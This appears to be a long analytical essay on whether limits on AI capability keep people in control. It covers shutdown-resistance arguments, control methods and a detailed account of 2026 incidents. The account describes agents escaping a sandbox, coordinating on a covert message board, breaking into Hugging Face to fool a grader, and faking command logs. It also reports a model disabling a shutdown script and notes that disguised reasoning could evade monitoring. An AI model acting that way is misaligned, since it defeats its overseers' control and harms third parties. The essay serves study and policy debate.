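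A critic can still object that all of this is recombination, but "nothing in math is totally without precedent", as the mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American. If a person had been the first to combine the 2016 and 2019 papers on soficity, and had cited them, mathematicians would have called it a discovery. Recombination distinguishes machines from people only if human discoveries involve something more, and critics would have to say what that is. Astra's checked solutions to open problems are strong evidence that AI systems can go beyond the answers in their training data. There is weaker evidence that they can develop new methods, and weaker evidence still that they can come up with new questions.

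### Work that nobody can specify precisely

Narayanan expects people to keep doing work that lacks a precise specification. Someone can state a conjecture exactly and leave a machine to prove it, but nobody can write down exactly what makes a paper worth reading or a research direction worth years of effort. As machines take over the tasks that people can specify, people would spend more time deciding what to work on and judging the results. The NeurIPS experiment fits this view, and so does the models' failure to design useful tests of AI systems for METR. Mathematicians also have to decide which of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts deserve their attention. According to Information Age, one mathematician found a manuscript so unintelligible that he would have thrown it straight in the bin had he received it as a journal editor.

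Those who expect AI to take over this work too can reply that people can't specify how to recognise a face either, yet machines learned to do it from examples. With enough examples of good and bad decisions, they can argue, machines could learn research judgement the same way. Kirgis and colleagues say that a reliable automatic way to judge research could bring quick progress through reinforcement learning. They don't know whether their AI reviewers are reliable enough, because both papers were bad and the reviewers might reject good papers too. They also acknowledge that AI might speed up AI research without mastering open-ended questions, if much of that research consists of improving measurable scores. Narayanan and Kapoor titled their own essay on the experiment "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", which allows that agents may be able to do it later.

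The lack of a precise specification of a good question doesn't look like an inherent limit, because young researchers also learn judgement without one, mostly from the criticism of more experienced colleagues. But this criticism is slow and expensive compared with running a proof checker, so it is reasonable to expect AI to improve more slowly at choosing questions than at answering them. A direct test would be to have agents and researchers propose questions in the same field, then ask experts which ones they would spend a year on, without telling them who proposed each.

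## What each position implies about controlling AI

It isn't obvious what limits on AI would imply about control, because a system that is bad at choosing research questions could still be good at breaking into computers. Some people who believe in limits conclude there is nothing to fear, and some who expect rapid progress conclude developers must slow down. Both conclusions depend on further assumptions about how AI systems will behave and what people will let them do.

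### From "no AGI" to "no takeover"

Landgrebe and Smith subtitled their book *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*, and they tell readers who worry about an immortal AI dictator to relax. They are arguing against the "Singularity", a point after which AI development becomes irreversible and uncontrollable. In their view, getting there would take a machine that can design a more intelligent one. It would need people's help at first, so it would have to be persuasive, and they think only an AGI could manage all this. They also deny that a machine can "will" a takeover. Their inference is roughly:

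1. No machine will ever be an AGI.
2. No machine will ever have a will of its own.
3. A machine could take control from people only if it were an AGI with a will of its own.
4. Therefore no machine will take control from people.

Even if the first two premises are true, the third is false if "taking control" includes any loss of control, not only a takeover of society. For people to lose control of a system, it must be good enough at the relevant tasks, have access to something that matters, and act against its instructions. It doesn't have to understand anything the way people do, or be good at much else.

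Simple programs have already escaped their makers' control. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another across the early internet. It usually didn't install itself on a machine that was already running a copy. But Morris expected administrators to fake this signal, so he made the program install itself anyway one time in seven. The copies piled up, and thousands of machines slowed to a halt. A friend posted instructions for stopping the program, but the network was so disrupted that the instructions arrived too late to help.

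Landgrebe and Smith could reply that Morris's program didn't rule the world. To hold power for years against people who keep trying to take it back, a machine would have to cope with one new situation after another, which they say machines can't do. If they are right, a permanent takeover is much less likely, but a system could still do enormous damage without one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks this could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Building a botnet mainly requires skill with computers, where AI systems are already strong.

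The premise about the will has a similar problem, because a system without a will can still pursue a goal, sometimes in ways nobody wanted. A chess program has no will in Landgrebe and Smith's sense, but it still moves its queen out of danger. Narayanan and Kapoor mention an agent trained on a boat-racing game that circled one area indefinitely, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the race.

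### Reasons to resist being switched off

Morris's program kept running because of a design mistake. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), argue that a capable system might resist interference for a more general reason. Russell's example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It has no survival instinct, but "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Bostrom adds that a system pursuing almost any goal would also benefit from keeping that goal unchanged and from acquiring resources. The argument about resistance goes:

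1. The system chooses the actions that it expects will best achieve its goal.
2. For almost any goal, it will achieve less if people switch it off or change the goal.
3. It is able to prevent this at little cost to the goal.
4. Therefore it will try to prevent it.

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a result of this kind for simplified decision problems. Suppose a system ends up in one state if people switch it off, and can choose among nine others if it stays on. If someone assigns values to the ten states at random, each state is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is the better choice nine times out of ten.

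Developers don't choose goals at random, though, and training doesn't produce systems that pursue a goal perfectly. Turner himself later worried that the theorem was misleading people about what training produces. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined Bostrom's list and found that even an agent with random goals would tend to preserve them and keep its options open. He found no similar tendency towards the other items on the list, and concluded that the argument supports predictions of catastrophe weakly at best.

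The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Landgrebe and Smith quote, objects as LeCun does that no law makes intelligent agents into "ruthless megalomaniacs". This is true, but it is a better reply to people who think that intelligence brings a desire for power than to Bostrom and Russell. They derive the resistance from whatever goal the system already has, so their argument applies to the coffee robot even though the robot isn't a megalomaniac.

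Russell and his colleagues also proposed a way to remove the incentive. In their "off-switch game" (2017), a robot is unsure whether people would like what it is about to do. Let U be the action's value to them. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or let a person decide. If the person always judges correctly, then

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

so letting the person decide is never worse for the robot. For example, suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that U is 10 and a 40 per cent chance that it is −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and deferring to the person is worth 6, because she blocks the action when it would do harm. But if she judges wrongly a fraction e of the time, deferring is worth 6 − 10e, and the robot does better to ignore her once e exceeds 0.4. The incentive to defer also disappears if the robot is certain that it knows what people want.

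Narayanan and Kapoor make a more practical objection to the thought experiment in which an AI system told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make as many as possible. They argue that nobody would give a system that much responsibility until it had proved reliable in less important work. If a robot sent to buy paperclips "as quickly as possible" ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. This is a good reply to the idea of a machine that takes orders too literally, but it is weaker against a system that behaves well during testing and differently once it has power. They call such deception an engineering problem, which may be right, though engineers still have to solve it. They note that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to help detect deception.

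Experiments on existing models are hard to interpret. In 2025 Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried a similar set-up with their company's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the resistance disappeared when they told it plainly that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing. So the cause may have been conflicting instructions rather than a drive to survive. But operators often give unclear instructions, so such resistance could cause trouble whatever its explanation.

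### Keeping capability from turning into power

Because Narayanan and Kapoor expect capability to increase indefinitely, they can't rely on a limit to keep people in charge. Their inference is roughly:

1. A system can escape human control only if it gains enough power.
2. Its power depends on the access and permissions that people give it.
3. People have the means to restrict these and to catch errors, and good reasons to do so.
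4. Therefore people can stay in control of even very capable systems.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues against requiring a person to approve every action an AI system takes. That would remove most of the benefit of automation, so either the person would start approving actions without checking them or a competitor with a less safe system would win. The paper favours a range of methods from other branches of engineering. Auditors can check how well a system does its job before it is deployed and periodically afterwards, and monitoring alerts people when it behaves unexpectedly. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state, while a circuit breaker stops it automatically when it crosses a set threshold. Regulators adopted new circuit breakers for stock trading after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. Under the principle of least privilege,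 a system gets only the access it needs for its task, so an agent that books flights can't open payroll records. Designers can also make actions reversible and have simpler, more reliable AI systems monitor the more capable ones.

Several imperfect safeguards can be very effective together. If three of them each miss one dangerous action in ten, and their failures are independent, all three will miss only one in a thousand. But suppose that some common weakness, such as a stolen administrator's password, disables all three in 2 per cent of cases. The chance that a dangerous action gets through is then

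0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021

or about one in 48. A capable system that looked for such weaknesses could make the safeguards fail together more often.

This is also the main difficulty with the second premise. People decide what access to give a system, but a system good at finding security flaws can obtain access that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. In computer security, at least, capability can produce power directly. Restricting access still helps, but only if the restrictions are strong enough to contain the system.

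The premise that people have good reasons to use these methods holds better in some industries than in others. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Waymo took a cautious approach to self-driving cars and leads the market, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They give social media as a counterexample. Companies in that industry have arguably neglected safety, because harm is hard to trace to a product and because competition from TikTok pushed its rivals to rely more on recommendation algorithms. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. They describe letting AI systems complete larger tasks from end to end as an "ever-present temptation", though they expect the resulting risks to discourage it.

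In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor said that keeping AI under control would take neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. Their position after the incidents of 2026 is more conditional. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* argues that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem. As agents improve, people will be able to control them only if they invest enough in developing new methods, turning existing research into usable tools, and changing AI companies so that they use those tools. Narayanan and Kapoor are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace. This position is easier to defend than the original claim, but it is no longer a prediction that people will stay in control, because they might not make the investment.

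### Who controls a social technology

Farrell and Shalizi deny that large models are on their way to becoming agents, and would rather ask how AI changes the power that some people have over others. On this view, if large models have no intentions, they can't take control of anything, and what matters is who controls them.

*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) objects to calling the agents in the Hugging Face attack "rogue" or "autonomous". It argues that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour, rather than on the environment the company designed or the decisions its managers made, risk building the company's legal defence for it. A company that sets agents a task and connects them to a network shouldn't escape blame by describing them as if they had acted on their own.

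A technology's lack of intentions doesn't guarantee that people can control it. A finance minister can be legally responsible for a currency and still be unable to stop a run on it. Similarly, managers may be to blame for releasing an agent that they can't stop. Narayanan and Kapoor accept both points, since they want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do but don't think holding companies liable shows engineers how to prevent the next incident.

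Who controls AI also affects which safeguards people should want. If the main danger is a machine that nobody can stop, it makes sense to let only a few closely supervised companies build the most capable systems. If the main danger is people using AI to dominate others, restricting development to a few companies could make things worse by concentrating power. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if many products depend on the same model, one flaw in it could affect them all.

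### Whether capability will outrun control

People who extrapolate trends often draw a more alarming conclusion. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the most sweeping claim, that nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his argument from an interview. He expects AI systems to keep improving and eventually modify themselves. Guaranteeing their safety would mean writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more, which nobody has ever done. Even formal verification, the mathematical checking of a program, can't provide complete certainty, especially if the program can store parts of its own code elsewhere, and a single failure could leave no chance to correct it. Yampolskiy compares permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine, the same comparison Landgrebe and Smith make for AGI.

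His premises support the conclusion that nobody can guarantee safety, but not that control will fail. If the chance of an irreversible failure is 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through a century without one is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If it is 0.01 per cent a year, the chance is about 99 per cent. And if the yearly risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the total risk never exceeds 2 per cent. The outcome therefore depends on how large the risk is and whether it falls. Neither can be inferred from the fact that software has bugs, most of which aren't catastrophic.

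Amodei makes a more moderate argument, and unlike Yampolskiy he thinks the problem is soluble:

1. AI is improving much faster than before, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors.
2. Unless developers slow down, capability could outrun people's ability to understand and control it.
3. A swarm as badly misaligned as the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage.
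4. Therefore developers must slow the rate at which they improve capabilities.

A highly capable AI system won't necessarily misbehave or escape human control. Amodei recognises this, since his third premise combines greater capability with a similar level of misalignment. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* distinguishes research on alignment, which tries to make systems pursue what their developers intend, from research on external control and security. If either improves fast enough, capability could keep growing without people losing control. The second premise therefore needs evidence about how fast alignment and control are improving, as well as trends in capability, and nobody has a measure of that progress comparable to METR's time horizon.

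Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that other people build carelessly or misuse. But an attacker may need to find only one flaw, while defenders have to find and fix them all, so AI that helps both sides may still shift the balance between them.

Slowing down can be sensible even if the second premise is uncertain, if people use the extra time well. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks researchers can learn a great deal from existing models, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He wants independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually an agreement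 with governments such as China's, but he isn't asking companies to stop training models. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. This limits how far anyone can slow down without an international agreement.

In his second essay, Amodei says that the risk of disaster from building AI isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll, but depends on how carefully people train, inspect and restrain their systems. He says the right choices can make it very small. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence.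 His objection is fair, because the risk could depend on people's choices even if no available choice makes it small. Yampolskiy's point that the risk can't be zero likewise doesn't show that it is large.

### Deferring to machines that lack judgement

Limits on AI can be dangerous, because people may trust a machine with work it can't do well. Harry Collins calls this "the Surrender" and thinks it is a more pressing danger than the Singularity. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in a 1976 book that since nobody knew how to make computers wise, people should not give them tasks that demand wisdom. He distinguished deciding, which a program can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement that people acquire by living a human life. He also warned that organisations had come to depend on programs that nobody understood any more, because so many people had patched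 them over the years.

Landgrebe and Smith support their scepticism about the Singularity by quoting the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who expects most of the danger to come from software that isn't smart enough to avoid "wreaking havoc on complex human institutions". But her point is hard to reconcile with AI without fear, because the surer someone is that machines lack judgement, the more she should worry about people who rely on them for it.

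People do rely on such machines. In Britain, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters between 1999 and 2015, largely because faulty accounting software called Horizon showed money missing from their branches. Many were convicted of thefts that had never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the company Epic that was supposed to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, partly because it took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In real hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

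Expertise only partly protects people from bad advice. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms after showing them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

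Better machines don't automatically solve this problem. If a system makes one error in 100 decisions, someone who reviews 200 a day will see about two errors daily. If it makes one in 10,000, she will see one about every 50 working days, and may have stopped looking carefully by then. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation also deprives operators of the practice they need to take over when something goes wrong. Better machines make fewer errors, but people become less able to catch those that remain. The same problem weakens human oversight of systems far more capable than Horizon.

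### Reasoning without knowing whether there is a limit

Nobody has to settle the dispute about limits before thinking about the risk. Let L be the claim that some inherent limit keeps AI below the human level in general, and let C be a serious loss of control within some stated period. Then

P(C) = P(L) × P(C | L) + P(not L) × P(C | not L)

The total risk is the chance that a limit exists times the risk if it does, plus the chance that no limit exists times the risk in that case. The numbers below are made up to show how this works.

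| | Chance of a limit | Risk if there is a limit | Risk if there is none | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident of a limit | 90% | 1% | 10% | 1.9% |
| Undecided | 50% | 1% | 10% | 5.5% |
| Doubtful of a limit | 10% | 1% | 10% | 9.1% |
| Confident of a limit, but worried about narrow systems | 90% | 5% | 10% | 5.5% |

Someone who is 90 per cent sure that AI has an inherent limit can still attribute more than half of the total risk to the chance that she is wrong. Someone equally sure, who thinks that narrow systems are fairly dangerous, can estimate the same total risk as someone who is undecided about limits. The dispute matters only to the extent that the risk differs depending on whether the limit exists. If the risk were 5 per cent either way, the total would be 5 per cent whatever anyone believed about limits. A safeguard that halves the risk in both cases also halves the total.

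Narayanan and Kapoor think that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. AI catastrophes have no useful record of similar cases and no precise model, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. They compare it to the risk from the asteroid 2024 YR4. In early 2025 astronomers estimated that the asteroid had about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but further measurements reduced that chance to almost zero.

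Their objection applies to the numbers in the table but not to the formula, which shows which beliefs affect the total even if nobody can quantify them. It also applies to anyone who treats the risk as negligible, since that is an estimate too.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend preparing to limit the damage from whatever happens, which they call resilience, rather than calculating expected costs and benefits. Many of their proposed measures, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report incidents, would help whether or not AI has a limit. But they also favour releasing models openly and making AI widely available for defence, which they admit could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously while being ready to change course. That is reasonable if superintelligence is unlikely or far off, so they too are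 relying on a rough estimate of the risk. Developers can't take back an open model once people have downloaded it, so readiness to change course is less useful for open release than for the other measures.

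## What the unauthorised actions of AI agents in 2026 show

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, without being told to. The agents had most of the shortcomings that are supposed to keep machines below the human level, so the intrusion is a good test of whether those shortcomings keep people in control.

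### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve some data called a flag. Many of the tasks are impossible because the specified weakness doesn't provide a way in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models.

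Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. But the agents could install software through an internal service, and in May some started using it to leave one another messages and reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. The people who dealt with an outage of the service in early July didn't realise what the agents had been doing. They rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board.

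OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate what happened next. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

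Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so they didn't need the answers to the test. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected an automatic marker to check how they had obtained the flag. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the marker worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

Over the weekend of 11 and 12 July, the agents spread through several of Hugging Face's internal systems and obtained credentials and some private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted monitoring with catching them and reports no sign of tampering with the models the company offers to the public. Staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker,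 so staff used an open model instead.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. They then got further into OpenAI's own systems, and on 19 July they gained full administrative access to a group of its research computers. An alarm alerted OpenAI's security staff the same day, and the company began stopping the test runs. By then the agents had been breaking their rules for the 11 days since testing resumed. OpenAI had temporarily lost control of them, because it could not promptly stop violations that nobody had noticed.

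Many agents wrote in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model produces before it acts, that the attack was outside their task. One agent stopped for this reason, then carried on when another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part, but of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked records of commands, though all the fakes Wijk and colleagues found were small trials.

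OpenAI gave the three investigators six days on its premises, excluded the later break-in to its own systems from their remit, and could remove non-public information from their report. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes complaints about these restrictions. There was too much text for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They didn't catch it lying, but weren't confident that they would have noticed. The details of what the agents intended are therefore less certain than the intrusion itself, which Hugging Face recorded independently.

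### Incidents at other organisations

Tondapu's *Is AI slipping beyond human control?* recounts four incidents, disclosed by Anthropic, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. In August the British government's AI Security Institute reported that agents had taken unauthorised actions on the internet in 10 of 122 test runs. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to support the change, but the project's maintainer rejected it. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* points out that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. The institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers.

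Most of these cases happened in tests with reduced safeguards or badly configured boundaries. On 9 October, Anthropic described more cases, including one in which a model submitted a sensitive form on a real website. The company said they had caused minimal harm, but several came from ordinary use rather than tests.

### The claimed limits, one by one

The agents could identify what was relevant well enough to find one another, divide up the work and get into another company's systems. Dreyfus thought a machine without bodily needs could not identify what was relevant. These agents had no bodies, but they didn't need them because their targets were all on computers.

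The agents also had no upbringing among people. Collins might say this is why they went wrong, since most people learn early that they shouldn't break into a company to pass a test. He objected that developers train a model on the internet first and try to correct its behaviour afterwards. If he is right, the lack of an upbringing makes AI systems harder to control.

Yiu and colleagues' argument that language models mostly imitate is no more reassuring, because breaking into a real company is hacking even if a model does it by imitation. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes someone who dismissed the attack because the model had learned from hacker stories and science fiction. But the agents found security flaws that nobody had known about, so they did more than repeat what they had read.

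Roli and colleagues argued that algorithms can't find a use for something unless someone has listed that use in advance. The agents turned a service for installing software into a message board. OpenAI thinks they learned to cooperate from training in which it let agents communicate, but in that training they had a tool made for communicating.

Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to fail in situations that differ from their training data. The agents did misjudge their situation badly, trying to fool a check that didn't exist. But this mistake led them to attack Hugging Face, so a machine that misunderstands a new situation may do more harm than one that understands it.

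The arguments about understanding and the will don't change what happened in the intrusion either, because, as with Searle's room, what the agents did doesn't depend on what, if anything, they experienced. The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) objects to saying that the agents "wanted" anything, and points out that they could have done all this without feeling loyalty or fearing death. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, takes some comfort from the fact that the system was trying to cheat on a test and had not set itself a high-level goal. But in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, he still calls the incident a wake-up call and expects more like it.

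The mathematical arguments are even less relevant to what the agents did. Getting into Hugging Face did not require proving a Gödel sentence. Van Rooij and colleagues claim that no feasible method can learn to behave like a person, but a program does not need to behave like a person to break into a computer.

Unreliability also offers little protection when there are many agents. As with repeated attempts at a proof, if each of 700 agents independently had only a 1 per cent chance of finding a way in, at least one would almost certainly succeed, and it could tell the rest. The real agents were far from independent and often got in each other's way, but they could share each discovery on the message board, so only one of them had to make it.

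So none of these shortcomings guarantees that people will stay in control. The agents' actions don't show that AGI is possible, because the agents needed to be good at only one kind of work, at which AI systems are unusually strong. Their actions also don't refute Landgrebe and Smith's claim that no machine will ever rule the world, because the agents had access to Hugging Face for about two and a half days and failed to achieve what they broke in for. But anyone who believes in an inherent limit now has to accept that systems below it can do what these agents did.

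### A warning or an ordinary failure

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the attack a major warning shot on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes her as saying it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks agents somewhat more ambitious and deceptive than these might try to keep a hidden group of agents running inside an AI company. The group could recruit the company's later, more capable models, weaken the company's monitoring, and grow. She expected agents to be able to set up such a group within six months, or by about the end of February 2027.

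Nobody knows how to measure the distance in "more than 50% of the way", and the figure is not a probability. Her forecast about capability can be checked, though. The agents did gain administrative access to some of OpenAI's computers, which would be an early step in her scenario. The later steps depend on staying hidden. Stuart Russell drew a similar warning from the incident in November, saying that such events could easily spread from computer networks to financial markets, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

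Others see the incident as a badly run test. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says in the institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practice would have prevented it. She thinks talk of autonomous machines suits OpenAI because it makes the product look powerful and excuses the company. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* that security researchers also thought the attack could have been stopped, and considered it noisy and old-fashioned.

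OpenAI's findings support them. The company had systems for monitoring models' chains of thought but didn't run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later experiment, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran it with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. These figures may be somewhat too favourable, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight.

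The monitoring also relies on agents' chains of thought showing what they are doing. Wijk and colleagues noticed that the agents worked hard to fake records of their actions but didn't seem to try to disguise their chains of thought. The monitoring will work much less well if later models learn to disguise them.

John Thickstun of Cornell University took a more dismissive view, and in July called the affair "primarily a public-relations story" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*). OpenAI does benefit when people think its models are powerful. But Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI admitted its part, when Hugging Face didn't yet know whose model was responsible. The affair also led to inquiries into OpenAI by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general (listed by Nguyen and colleagues).

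Khlaaf and Cotra can both be right, because Khlaaf explains why the attack happened and Cotra predicts what more capable agents will do. They disagree about how much ordinary precautions will help. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve. If they are right, developers also have to change what agents try to do. OpenAI similarly called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

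### Whether the normal-technology view fits

Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended restricting what AI systems can reach and monitoring what they do. OpenAI restricted its agents' access with a sandbox that failed to contain them, and it left its best monitoring switched off. The incident therefore fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view of which safeguards matter, but fits less well with their expectation that companies would use those safeguards. *AI as Normal Technology* predicted that controlling AI would become a growing part of people's jobs, but hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company for days before anyone at OpenAI noticed.

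They conceded this in an essay on the incidents, published in AI as Normal Technology in September. They write that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and paid too little attention to the dangers of developing and testing models, as opposed to releasing them widely. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as computer security, while remaining weak in others.

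They still side mostly with the security experts, and think an extra dollar spent on controlling agents will probably do more good than one spent on alignment. They also reject the idea that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself. They would rather defend against specific dangers, and they now consider hacking an urgent one.

Narayanan and Kapoor count the incidents as a success for their framework, because they had predicted that dangerous behaviour would emerge gradually. They point out that these agents attracted worldwide attention while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. This is a reasonable reading of the known incidents, but an agent that covered its tracks well would not be among them, so the known cases will make agents look clumsier than they are. The incidents also involve only the models of mid-2026, and more capable models may hide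 their actions better.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. When it published its account on 26 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It also began requiring chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. For models as capable as Astra, the rule covers all tool use. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

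Thirty minutes is a great improvement on 11 days, and short compared with the three days between the new message board and the attack. Half an hour may still be too long for faster agents, and OpenAI says it eventually wants severe cases to trigger an automatic shutdown. The company is also training models to report broken tasks or stop, instead of looking for a way around them, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

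In September OpenAI disclosed six other cases of unexpected or worrying behaviour and announced a new system for reporting them, according to The Indian Express. On 18 November the company disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI isn't sure of the cause, but suspects a side effect of safety training that teaches models to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in the material that a model reads.
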